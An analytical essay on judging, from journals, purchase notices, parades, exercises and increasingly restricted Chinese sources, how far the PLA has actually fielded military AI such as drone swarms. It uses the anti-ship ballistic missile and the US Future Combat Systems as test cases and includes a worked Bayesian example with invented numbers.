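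Chinese researchers, like researchers everywhere, also borrow from foreign work. Some at the Second Artillery Engineering College wrote that engineers had already overcome the technical obstacles to hitting ships with ballistic missiles. A reader could easily have mistaken this for news about a Chinese weapon, but the sources they cited were English-language papers. Chinese authors also published more than fifty commentaries on the Pershing II, an American missile with a steerable warhead. The early ones were mostly overviews and translations of foreign press reports, which show that people in China were interested in the missile but not that anyone was building one. Later articles, by named experts at government institutes, contained research that China could have used in its own missiles.

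Time lags make it hard to match papers with weapons. In 2000, engineers in Beijing published a study of how to guide a warhead towards a slowly moving target. In April 2009, the US Air Force's intelligence centre still described the Chinese anti-ship missile as "not yet deployed". Software may spread much faster than missiles, because a unit can install it on equipment it already has. If so, the survey by Wang and colleagues, which covers articles up to July 2025, could be missing software that units have since received.

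Citation counts don't solve these problems. Wang and colleagues note that even a high count might not reflect whether anyone had applied a study in military operations. A paper that helped one regiment recognise one type of radar might collect three citations, far fewer than the hundreds that a general review of swarm research might collect from other academics.

### Where units report using AI

Wang and colleagues found that PLA units describe using AI for logistics, but that AI to speed up the OODA loop or coordinate many machines appears only as a concept. The army, navy and air force have all reported that local units use AI to manage warehouses and are moving towards fully automated ones. Many articles and news stories also cover AI in military education and simulator training.

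The simplest explanation for the difference is that AI is easier to use in warehouses. Shelves don't move, nobody jams the scanners, and Chinese factories already use AI to manage stock, so the PLA can adapt software that works. This also makes reports of such use believable, although a news story about a "smart warehouse" doesn't prove that the warehouse delivers parts faster.

But Wang and colleagues point out that Chinese media also cover AI in logistics in a depth they rarely give to weapons or tactics. They would probably report on a brigade's working warehouse but might never mention a working swarm. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the survey can't show how much each contributes.

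Wang and colleagues argue that the journals they studied are a meaningful sample of the PLA's efforts, because the research matches the PLA's stated aim of better kill chains. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers who want funding have good reason to choose topics that fit official aims, whether or not their work ever reaches a military unit.

They leave open how often ideas from PLA journals reach deployment, and whether the journals give reliable early warning of what the PLA will field. They recommend comparing the literature with field tests, exercises and deployments. A fair test would take a list of topics from, say, the journals of 2015, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many had reached ordinary units ten years later. Until someone does that, analysts have to estimate how much a large number of papers on a topic should change their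 assessments.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio helps with this by measuring how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The claim here is that the PLA has fielded swarm coordination. All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

An analyst might start by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the PLA has fielded swarm coordination. Out of 100 militaries in the PLA's position, the analyst would then expect about 20 to have fielded it and 80 not to have.

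The analyst then finds many technical papers on swarms. Such papers are very likely if a military has fielded the technology (probability 0.9), but also likely if it has not (0.7), because academics like the subject. So 18 of the 20 militaries with swarms would have such papers, as would 56 of the 80 without. Of these 74 militaries, 18 have swarms, so finding the papers raises the estimate only slightly, from 20 to 24 per cent.

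Credible reports from units are stronger evidence that a technology is in service. Suppose they appear with probability 0.5 if it is in service and 0.05 if it is not. Then 10 of the 20 technologies in service and 4 of the 80 not in service would have such reports, so the probability that a technology with them is in service rises to 10 in 14, or 71 per cent.

| What the analyst finds | Militaries with swarms (of 20) | Militaries without (of 80) | Probability of fielding |
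|---|---|---|---|
| Many technical papers | 18 | 56 | 24% |
| Credible reports from units | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| No such reports | 10 | 76 | 12% |
| No such reports, with strict secrecy | 19 | 76 | 20% |

Each row starts again from 20 per cent. The third row shows that finding no reports is also evidence, because half of the militaries with swarms would have produced some. In the last row, secrecy is so strict that reports are equally rare (0.05) whether or not the military has swarms, so finding none is not evidence either way and the estimate stays at 20 per cent. Disagreements about what the PLA's silence means are often disagreements about which of these two rows applies.

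Analysts who count papers can misapply the same arithmetic. The likelihood ratio for the papers is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3. If one project produces ten papers and an analyst applies this ratio once for each, the estimate climbs from 20 to 76 per cent, which is higher than the estimate from credible reports from units. But the ten papers may share the same authors, grant, simulator and drones. Once the first has appeared, the other nine are likely to follow whether or not any brigade ever receives the system, so their own ratios are close to 1. Papers from ten unconnected institutes would count for more, though even these institutes might all be responding to the same call for proposals.

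The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. Credible unit reports raise an estimate of 5 per cent to only 34 per cent, but raise one of 50 per cent to 91 per cent. The papers would change the estimate little from any starting point, raising 50 per cent to 56 per cent.

The most doubtful number is probably the 0.05 for mistaken or misleading reports from units. Official media may call any large group of drones a swarm, even if each has its own pilot. If that raised the figure to 0.25, a report would lift the estimate from 20 to only 33 per cent. So the details of a report matter a lot. *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), published by China Military Online in August, contains footage of army troops training with robot dogs and drones. It covers soldiers rather than researchers, but the caption describes coordination between people and machines, which is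 possible without any coordination among the machines.

The CETC institute's article is more relevant. Liang reports that it describes China as speeding up its move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to "systematic deployment". But CETC makes military electronics and wants the PLA to buy more of them, and the article's wording implies that the move is not yet complete. The article probably justifies raising the estimate somewhat above 20 per cent, but it is much weaker evidence than a brigade's account of how its swarm performed in an exercise.

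### The anti-ship ballistic missile

An anti-ship ballistic missile flies in a high, fast arc like other ballistic missiles, but its warhead steers towards a moving ship at the end of the flight. No country had one in service in 2009, when Erickson and Yang published their survey. China wanted one mainly to keep American aircraft carriers out of a war over Taiwan. The United States had sent carriers to the area during a crisis in 1995 and 1996, and China had been unable to respond. Larry Wortzel, then the US Army's attaché in Beijing, later recalled a senior Chinese officer telling him in 1996 that China would sink the carriers with ballistic missiles.

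Chinese authors generally agreed that the PLA had to detect a carrier, track it, get past its defences, hit it while it moved and do enough damage. They disagreed about whether China could do all this. Pessimists thought a ship would be hard for satellites to find in so much ocean, while optimists answered that a carrier sends out many radio signals and can't always manoeuvre freely. Only two authors directly claimed that China already had such a weapon.

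The missile force's 2004 handbook, the most authoritative source, was excellent evidence that the PLA wanted an anti-ship missile, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether units had one. It set out five ways to use the missiles against a carrier group, from warning shots in front of the ships to warheads that would disable their radar, without mentioning that the missile might still be years away. Erickson and Yang caution that Chinese doctrinal books often discuss theoretical capabilities as if they existed, which American joint publications typically do not.

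Erickson and Yang rightly concluded that the Chinese literature showed deep interest in the missile and serious work on it, but did not establish whether China had it or was close to having it. They also thought China might soon test and field the missile, and they had better reasons for thinking so than the number of papers.

One reason was how the literature was changing. The U.S. Naval Institute's *On the Verge of a Game-Changer* (2009), a shorter version of the survey, described the discussion as "increasingly widespread, technical, and operationally focused". Another reason was where the authors worked. Many came from the missile force's engineering college, but the second most prominent institution was the force's equipment department, which suggested that somebody was at least considering a purchase. An officer from a naval representative office had also written two of the articles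 with missile engineers, as one might expect if the navy was helping to develop the weapon. Academics are much more likely than procurement staff to write about weapons that nobody plans to buy, so these clues were stronger evidence of a real programme than another paper modelling guidance would have been.

They also checked the arguments against what they knew of physics and of China's equipment. They were unconvinced by some pessimists' claim that the warhead would have to slow down so much to aim that defenders could easily shoot it down. Others had overlooked how much China might see by combining satellites with radars on land. A reader who only counted optimists and pessimists would have missed both mistakes.

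China did field the missile. By 2013 Erickson was writing about the DF-21D as a real threat to American ships, although the PLA still had trouble combining data from different sensors and identifying a carrier in the open ocean. A later press report, reproduced in Erickson's *The China Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile (ASBM) Bookshelf*, described China as the only country with such missiles in service and named a second type, the DF-26. A 2020 report in the same collection covers a missile launch that a source linked to keeping other forces out of the South China Sea. Launching a missile into the sea is much easier than hitting a moving carrier that is defending itself, so combat performance remained uncertain long after the missile was in service.

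This case shows that a careful reader can recognise a serious programme before the weapon arrives, but not how often that happens. People remember the anti-ship missile because it was built, and they rarely look back at the Chinese guidance papers that never led to a weapon.

### Future Combat Systems

The US Army's Future Combat Systems was the largest and most ambitious purchase the Army had ever planned. It was meant to equip whole brigades with new armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and munitions, connected by a wireless network. The original design had 18 systems, plus the network and the soldier. The vehicles would be light enough to travel in a C-130 transport aircraft, because soldiers who saw the enemy first would need less armour. Military writers today make similar promises about AI.

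A foreign analyst would have found a large and impressive literature. The Army published a vision of its future force, wrote a detailed plan for how the brigades would fight, promised to send a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, and began full development in May 2003. The plans were official and had a budget and contracts behind them, so they would have met most criteria for an authoritative source.

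RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a review requested by the Army, explains how the programme went wrong. The Army had used wargames to find problems with its ideas, but came to treat the results as proof that the ideas worked. The games assumed technology that nobody had built. The two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and real-time intelligence on the enemy, had the weakest technical foundations. People involved complained of a "propaganda campaign" that greatly exaggerated what the programme could deliver, and public promises made it hard for officials to lower their demands.

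Auditors noticed much of this at the time. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2007 report by the Government Accountability Office, recalled earlier findings that the programme lacked firm requirements, mature technologies and a realistic cost estimate. Two years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) found that:

- four critical technologies were still below the minimum acceptable maturity after at least six years of development;
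- the Army had relied heavily on simulations and had demonstrated little real hardware and software;
- nobody had shown that most of the network would work;
- the programme had spent about 60 per cent of its development money, with the most expensive work still to come.

The Army estimated the total cost at $159 billion, and GAO did not think that would be enough. In February 2010 the Army was due to ask Congress for the first money to produce the main systems, before it had received most of the prototypes or finished the key tests.

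Army generals disputed these findings within days. According to DefenceTalk's *GAO Report Mischaracterizes Army Efforts on FCS* (2009), Lieutenant General Ross Thompson did not know how the auditors had arrived at a $21 billion cost increase. A foreign reader who trusted the generals because they ran the programme would have chosen the worse source.

Later in 2009 Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, signed a memorandum that formally ended the programme, as IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* reported. He directed the Army to replace it with several smaller programmes, one of which would send the first finished pieces to seven infantry brigades. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* describes the Army's plan to deliver packages of surviving technology every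 two years. By 2009 most of the individual technologies had reached the minimum level of maturity, according to RAND, but the Army could not make them work together on time and within budget. A technical paper normally covers one component, so it would have been little help in predicting this problem.

The Army's central idea also worked badly in real wars. The Army had expected the advantages it was designing for a major conventional war to apply equally well to other kinds of conflict. RAND concluded that fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan disproved this, because no achievable amount of battlefield intelligence could replace physical protection. Soldiers there often could not spot a roadside bomb in time, however good their network was.

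### Why one arrived and the other didn't

In 2005, an analyst could have found official documents, enthusiastic authors and plenty of technical work on both the Chinese missile and the American brigade. The analyst could not have told from the amount of writing or its authority which one would reach units.

The engineering would have been a better guide. The PLA planned to modify a missile it already had, and the Pershing II, in service from 1983, had shown that a ballistic missile could carry a steerable warhead. The US Army was trying to develop dozens of new technologies at once, and almost all of them depended on a network that did not exist. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Chinese missile also needed a complicated network of sensors. Still, a project that adds one difficult part to a working system seems more likely to succeed than one that needs many new parts to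 work together.

Chinese ideas for AI include both kinds of project. Formation flying adds software to drones that China already makes in large numbers, and researchers can test it with a few aircraft and then with more. Order dispatch is much more like Future Combat Systems, because it works only if the networks of several services work. Before reading any journals, an analyst could reasonably start with a higher estimate for formation flying than for order dispatch.

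## What do purchases, parades and exercises add?

Purchase notices are stronger evidence than journal articles of what the PLA is seriously trying to get. A PLA unit that asks companies to bid for drone software has to find money for it and normally sets a delivery date, while an academic can publish a paper on the same subject without doing either. A military with no plans to use AI would be unlikely to advertise for thousands of AI products.

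A request is also some evidence that the buyer did not yet have the product. A unit that advertises for software to control 80 aircraft probably lacked such software when it wrote the notice, although it may have wanted a better version or a second supplier. It is much harder to find out whether the unit ever got what it wanted, because the public notices follow a purchase only as far as the choice of supplier. The unit may cancel the purchase, or the winning company may deliver late or supply something useless. The PLA does not advertise its secret projects at all.

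### CSET's studies of the notices

CSET has published the largest studies of these documents. The first, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), is the analysis of equipment contracts that Stokes cited to the congressional commission. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected notices announcing who won AI-related contracts. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied requests for proposals, which describe the products in more detail.

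| Study | Documents | Period | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* | 343 equipment contracts | 2020 | What kinds of AI does the PLA buy? |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices | 2023–2024 | Who supplies it? |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests | 2023–2024 | What does the PLA ask for in command, sensing, communications and cyber operations? |

The counts of 343 and 2,857 contracts cannot be used to measure growth in purchases, because the researchers covered different periods and searched in different ways. McFaul and colleagues offer a better comparison, counting 1,039 AI-related awards published by the PLA between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a rise of 16 per cent, but their counts give 20 per cent. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent, to $183.2 million. Some of the growth may come from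 units publishing more of their purchases.

The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. This total can't show how China's spending compares with America's, because it leaves out everything secret. "AI-related" is a broad category here, covering virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data collection as well as language models and autonomous vehicles.

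Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned firms or the research institutions did.

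This is good evidence that the PLA buys from newer companies, as military-civil fusion intends, but it does not show that private firms now do most of the work. Eleven of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, and 764 is just over a quarter of all the awards. Some of the "nontraditional" companies almost certainly have state connections that they do not advertise. A public contract may also lead to further work, because a company that does well can be invited to bid for contracts that the PLA never announces.

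### What the PLA asked for

In some of their requests for *decision support*, units asked for software that would read news, social media and business data and predict unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. Another request was for a system that could control more than 80 "airborne assets" at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues describe were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage. The researchers say little about choosing which weapon should hit which target, the central step in order dispatch. The PLA may not be buying software for that step yet, or may be buying it secretly from established arms companies.

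Many requests concerned *the sea*, particularly finding submarines, where the PLA thinks the United States has an advantage. Units wanted AI to recognise vessels from sonar recordings, help torpedoes home in on their targets and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also wanted a lot of background data on noise, saltiness and temperature. Differences in temperature and salt bend sound as it travels, so a sonar operator who doesn't know the local conditions may miss a submarine. Probasco and colleagues assume all of this has a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer. That is reasonable, but the same data is also useful for safe navigation and ocean research.

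For *space*, the PLA requested algorithms that would calculate a satellite's orbit, detect when it changed, and let satellites in low orbits observe those higher up. It also asked for tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. These requests are short and hard to interpret. An "algorithm" for calculating orbits may be ordinary physics with no AI, and the Chinese word 目标 can mean either a target for a weapon or an object that a sensor has picked up.

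The requests for *deepfakes*, or realistic faked video and audio, are much more explicit. One unit wanted a system that would gather video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Operators could search the library, put faces from it on people in other videos, and generate new scenes with voices. Another request was for software to detect deepfakes, with four detection models. A third was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so some of this technology is probably aimed at people inside China.

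Many of the requests were more mundane. One, for a security system, included over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Probasco and colleagues left most robots for a later study, but the PLA also issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs in November 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

Most of the budgets were small, and many units wanted the finished product within three to six months of signing. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas quickly and expects some to fail. Small budgets and short deadlines would also fit a simpler explanation, that units are buying products companies already sell, such as camera systems for base gates, which need little experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, as one would expect, because these take longer than six months to develop.

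The PLA may be less adventurous than the short deadlines suggest. Many requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes new start-ups.

### Checking the findings

Outsiders can't readily check the 2026 study. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues quote them without citing the documents, which they consider sensitive. They invite readers with questions about sources to contact them, but a reader still can't look up the deepfake request to see which unit wrote it, what it would pay or whether the quotation leaves out something important.

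They also don't count requests by task, explaining that many requests cover several tasks and others give too little detail to classify. They mention areas where they "noted a concentration of effort", such as undersea sensing, but that could mean 50 requests or 500. The reason is fair, but readers have to rely on the researchers' impression of what was common. All three specialise in a possible war with China, so they might well remember requests about submarines better than requests for office software.

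Researchers used keywords and a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out and translate the 9,000 documents, and checked some of the results by hand. The collection includes open tenders, requests for price quotations and announcements that a unit intends to buy something later, so one purchase could account for more than one document. The 2,857 awards therefore don't show that about a third of the 9,000 requests succeeded. CSET also did not match the two sets, and a batch of awards from early 2023 is missing.

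Independent readings of PLA notices confirm at least part of the picture. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reporters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchase records, and also concluded that the PLA was pursuing automatic target recognition and decision support. The reporters could not establish whether all the products had been built, according to BusinessWorld's reprint of the investigation.

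### Commercial language models

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick (CSET, April 2026), gives newer examples, including some from 2025, of requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In August 2025 one PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, or to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

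McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because a request to deploy a model shows only that a unit wants to use it. They acknowledge elsewhere that the notices can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. They promised a fuller report on the PLA's purchases of language models, but it was not in CSET's list of publications in early October 2026, and there was no sign of it by early December.

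In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published more notices in a joint report. The committees were investigating American companies that use Chinese models and wanted to restrict their use, so they had a reason to choose alarming examples. Some of the notices are fairly ordinary, though. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), in October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu models for an office network, and it later sought DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to help write medical records. In January 2026 it sought servers that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek for an "intelligent command information system".

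One of the committees' examples may repeat one of CSET's. McFaul and Bresnick cite a March 2025 notice for a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, with DeepSeek supporting "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees cite a notice dated 10 July, also for a cyber range, that uses the same two phrases. The notices could describe two projects with borrowed wording, or one project that the PLA advertised twice, so an analyst should not count them as two independent signs of interest.

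A request in May for several model families to run on an internal network without internet access is more informative. Companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. The PLA can do this without the company's help or knowledge. An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military, the Taipei Times reported. That may be true, but a purchase notice that names DeepSeek is not evidence for it.

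### American chips

The notices also list specific hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s, powerful AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Companies need a US licence to sell them to China. The laboratory wanted them for modelling how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors, with help from DeepSeek and Qwen. Two months later another request specified a server with Nvidia's H20 chips. In July 2024 a unit had asked to rent supercomputer time and required the supplier to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick say there are hundreds of requests like these from 2023 to 2026.

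This is good evidence against the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips, since at least some units clearly want them. Bresnick adds in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress the PLA was "aggressively" seeking them.

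The notices are much weaker evidence of how many American chips the PLA has. Sixteen H100s fill about two ordinary servers, enough to run or adapt a medium-sized model but far too few to train a leading one. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of these chips, and that many other requests require Chinese technology. Reuters could not tell whether the chips in the documents it saw were stockpiled before the American restrictions began.

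McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless argue that tighter restrictions would slow the PLA. Chinese companies trained many of their models on American chips, and the PLA uses those models, so fewer chips should eventually mean worse military software. The argument is strongest for tasks that need the newest models, such as cyberattacks. It is weaker for translation and paperwork, which the PLA can already do with downloaded models that export rules cannot remove.

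### The parade and the 200 drones

Unlike purchase notices, parades let observers see that equipment exists, but they usually reveal little about its price or quantity. At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, the PLA gave the most prominence to unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. Specialists can learn quite a lot from photographs of such equipment, including its size, visible sensors and approximate payload. But photographs don't show the software or whether an aircraft displayed on a lorry can fly.

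One of the weapons on display was the Hurricane 3000, a truck that is supposed to disable drones with microwaves. The parade was good evidence that the truck existed. The only source for its range is Norinco, the company that makes and sells it, which said in January 2026 that it worked at up to three kilometres (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026, in *PLA Watch*).

Air shows have the same limitation. Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, previewed software called Hongshan for the show that opens in Zhuhai on 7 December. Its maker demonstrated coordinated drone flights with an earlier version in 2024 and now says the software can also direct ground vehicles and boats. Zhuhai is the only regular event where the public can look closely at Chinese weapons, according to Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, but many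 of them are export models. China's own brigades may get a different version of an export drone, or may not get one at all.

On 20 January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 NUDT drones. This report is more useful than a parade because the drones flew. According to the broadcast, they launched in quick succession and switched between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking. The researcher Xiang Xiaojia said that the drones could plan their own routes when jammed, and that the team had tested this under electromagnetic interference (DroneXL, 2026).

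"Control" is slightly misleading, because the soldier only tells the group what to achieve. Even then, the number of drones per person is weak evidence of how capable the software is. Companies fly thousands of drones from one computer at light shows, because each drone follows a precalculated path. The hard part is reassigning the work after an enemy shoots down 30 drones, or when half the group can't communicate with the other half.

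The EurAsian Times (2026) described Atlas, a CETC system in which one command vehicle controls up to 96 drones. That is fewer than half as many as in the NUDT test, but it may be the more impressive claim. Atlas has launch, command and support vehicles, and CETC showed the launch vehicle in 2024, so it looks much more like something a brigade could take into the field than a university experiment does. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes CETC's engineers as saying that the drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Without any signal, the drones couldn't share what they had just detected, so they would have to rely on an earlier plan and their own cameras. That may be enough to hit a fixed target, but hitting ships that scatter would be much harder.

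A successful demonstration proves that the system worked at least once, in conditions its makers chose. It is very weak evidence of how often the system works. Suppose a swarm completes its mission one time in ten. If the team makes ten attempts, it has about a 65 per cent chance of filming at least one success. If it releases only that footage, viewers cannot tell whether the other attempts failed.

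### What outsiders could learn from exercises

Exercises are more informative than displays because ordinary units have to use the equipment. On 4 January 2026, state television showed a Chinese navy unit defending itself against waves of low-flying attack drones. Morris and colleagues conclude that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements and no longer limited to special exercises. If so, the PLA has made considerable progress towards fielding drones and defences against them. The footage is weaker evidence for swarms, since drones can attack in waves on a timetable without communicating with each other.

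An independent observer could settle some of this, ideally by choosing the targets without warning, jamming the radio links, taking several drones out of the group in mid-flight and recording every failure. The PLA is unlikely to invite anyone to do that, but foreign ships and aircraft near an exercise can still count the drones, pick up their radio signals and time their reactions to unexpected events. If the drones keep changing course together after such an event, they are probably coordinating. If they fly on as before, they may be following a fixed plan, or they may have instructions to ignore the event.

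Observers already confirm simpler facts by comparing reports from both sides. In January 2026 the PLA said it had carried out routine flight training around the Pratas Islands, which Taiwan controls, and Taiwan's defence ministry reported that a Chinese reconnaissance drone had briefly entered the islands' airspace. Outsiders can therefore be confident that the PLA operates such drones there, but neither report shows how much of the flight was autonomous.

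People who meet the PLA regularly can also judge how well it uses what it has. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed sailors, pilots and soldiers from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and other countries who had dealt with Chinese forces directly. They conclude from these interviews and from written sources that the PLA could have serious trouble in wartime with targets it has not planned for. Order dispatch is meant to solve this problem, so this is some evidence that the PLA does not yet have a version that works well. The evidence is limited because most of the people interviewed are anonymous and had seen the PLA only in peacetime. Jones and colleagues also set out to examine weaknesses, to balance studies that concentrate on China's strengths.

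They also list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the ways corruption could weaken the PLA in a war. If units exaggerate to their superiors, a brigade's account of a successful exercise with AI deserves less trust. The most doubtful number in the earlier calculation about swarms was the probability that a unit's report is misleading, and falsified records are a reason to set it higher. Foreign crews who watched the same exercise would have no stake in the brigade's score.

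## What do closed databases, censorship and possible deception do to the evidence?

Foreigners can read less Chinese military writing now than they could ten years ago. Beijing has closed some kinds of sources and left others open, so the texts still available may give a lopsided picture. It has also become harder to tell whether nobody wrote about a subject or foreigners can't read what people wrote.

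### CNKI closes and partly reopens

CNKI, the database Bresnick searched for his survey, holds an estimated 90 per cent or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). It had about 1,600 institutional users outside the mainland. From 1 April 2023, CNKI cut foreign institutions off from some of its collections. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that these institutions lost access to master's and doctoral theses, conference proceedings, the census and statistical yearbooks.

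The main journal collection stayed open, so a foreign researcher could still read an article by a professor at NUDT. But they could not read the thesis of the student who had run the experiments. This loss matters because a thesis often has room for the test conditions and failed attempts that a short article leaves out.

In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think-tanks had helped prompt the restrictions. According to Bloomberg's summary, *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*, senior officials had grown concerned about research that used public Chinese data on sensitive subjects, such as cooperation between the PLA and private organisations. The studies that caught their attention included CSET's "Silicon Twist", which used thousands of purchase records to examine the PLA's access to American-designed AI chips, and another CSET study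 on how Beijing recruits talent abroad. The newspaper also named the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank.

CSET confirmed that it had received notice in March of changes to its CNKI access, but its spokeswoman said it did not know what had triggered them. The Journal relied on unnamed people and presented the think-tanks' studies as only part of the reason for the restrictions. Beijing was already tightening its control of data, and had begun requiring official reviews of major data exports in September 2022. The restrictions also covered census tables, which have little to do with military chips. The studies may still have made the restrictions come sooner or reach further.

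CNKI began to restore access in March 2024. *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), a list from East View, the company that distributes the database abroad, shows that conference proceedings, yearbooks, the census, and theses in the humanities, education, social sciences and economics were back. Patents and all other theses were still closed. By April, theses in every subject had returned, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). But Victor's *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) reports that some journals related to national security were still inaccessible later that year.

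### The wider pattern

Victor, a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, interviewed specialists in government, universities, the press and business. He argues that access to Chinese information used to loosen and tighten in cycles, but that it is now tightening across many areas at once. Some of his figures are:

- Chinese ministries published 88 per cent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022.
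- The New York Times had 12 correspondents in China in 2008 and two by 2024.
- About 15,000 American students a year went to China in the early 2010s, and 700 in 2023.

These figures start from an unusually open period. Under Mao, the CIA had to rely partly on refugees' stories and smuggled newspapers, so outsiders are still far better informed today than they were in 1962.

The loss of military publications matters more for judging the PLA. Until Xi's reorganisation, each of China's seven military regions had its own newspaper, which covered everyday operational matters that the national military press usually leaves out. These newspapers closed when Beijing abolished the regions. Books on Chinese military thought have also disappeared from shops and websites since the 2010s.

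Public access to PLA publications had worsened by July 2026, according to Morris. *China Military Science*, one of the two most authoritative PLA journals, no longer appeared to be available to the public. The PLA had withdrawn its air force and navy newspapers several years earlier and had published no defence white paper since 2019. The only authoritative textbook on how the PLA would fight a campaign dated from 2006. The Central Military Commission issued new guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but has never released the full text.

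Rules from February 2025 also restrict what people in China may post online about the military. They cover weapons tests, exercises, deployments and unit structure, unless the PLA has already disclosed the information. The rules threaten one of the better remaining sources, Chinese enthusiasts who post about new equipment on social media. Morris thought it was too early to measure the effect, but he saw signs that the rules were deterring people from posting.

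Technical journals have stayed more accessible than strategy journals, so Wang and colleagues could still survey them. Foreign readers who rely on open sources will therefore see many officers and engineers working on algorithms and few discussing what wars the algorithms are for. Some of that imbalance may result from the closures rather than from a real imbalance within the PLA.

When a Chinese government website won't load abroad, the cause may be deliberate blocking or a poor network. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible, but only about 10 per cent of the total showed clear signs of deliberate blocking. Most of the other failures seemed to come from slow or fragmented networks. Local officials also respond differently to pressure from above, so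 neighbouring provinces may have quite different policies.

### Publishing an analysis can destroy its source

Chinese officials worry about what foreigners can learn by combining individually harmless documents, as Costello and McReynolds did with PLA bidding documents. Brussee cites a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets agency, which warned that big data "blurs the boundaries between confidential and non-confidential data". In 2022 the government told its agencies to guard against leaks of this kind.

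Officials often can't know in advance which documents will be revealing, but they can find them afterwards in the footnotes of foreign studies. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office drew on Chinese government websites for a report on Xinjiang. The authorities then took several of the sources down and later put them back without the sensitive passages.

Researchers disagree about what to do. In 2023 some China specialists criticised the two Washington think-tanks for citing sources that Beijing then closed. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back, because somebody will eventually use any data that is open. Victor suggests that the American government consider protecting fragile public sources as it protects secret ones.

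Other researchers can't check studies that withhold their citations, as CSET's study of PLA requests did. A better compromise would be to save copies of the source documents before publishing a study, deposit them in a library and let other researchers inspect them. That would preserve the old documents but would not guarantee access to new ones. A source may therefore support one good study but never allow the comparison over time that would show whether the PLA is making progress.

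This also affects which sources remain available. A collection still open in 2026 may be open partly because nobody has yet found anything embarrassing in it.

### What Americans have closed

The United States has also made Chinese military writing harder for its own public to read. For decades the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and speeches, and universities could buy the translations. Some of the Chinese military texts it translated existed only on paper. In 2013 the CIA ended the subscription service that supplied the translations to libraries and universities. In 2016 it absorbed the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's successor, and most people outside the government lost access.

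Morris wants Congress to move this work to the Library of Congress. He accepts that money and copyright were obstacles, and that software now makes translation much easier. But software can translate only the texts a reader already has. He adds that American research centres increasingly keep their own studies of the PLA from the public, so an outsider may be unable to read either the Chinese original or the American analysis of it.

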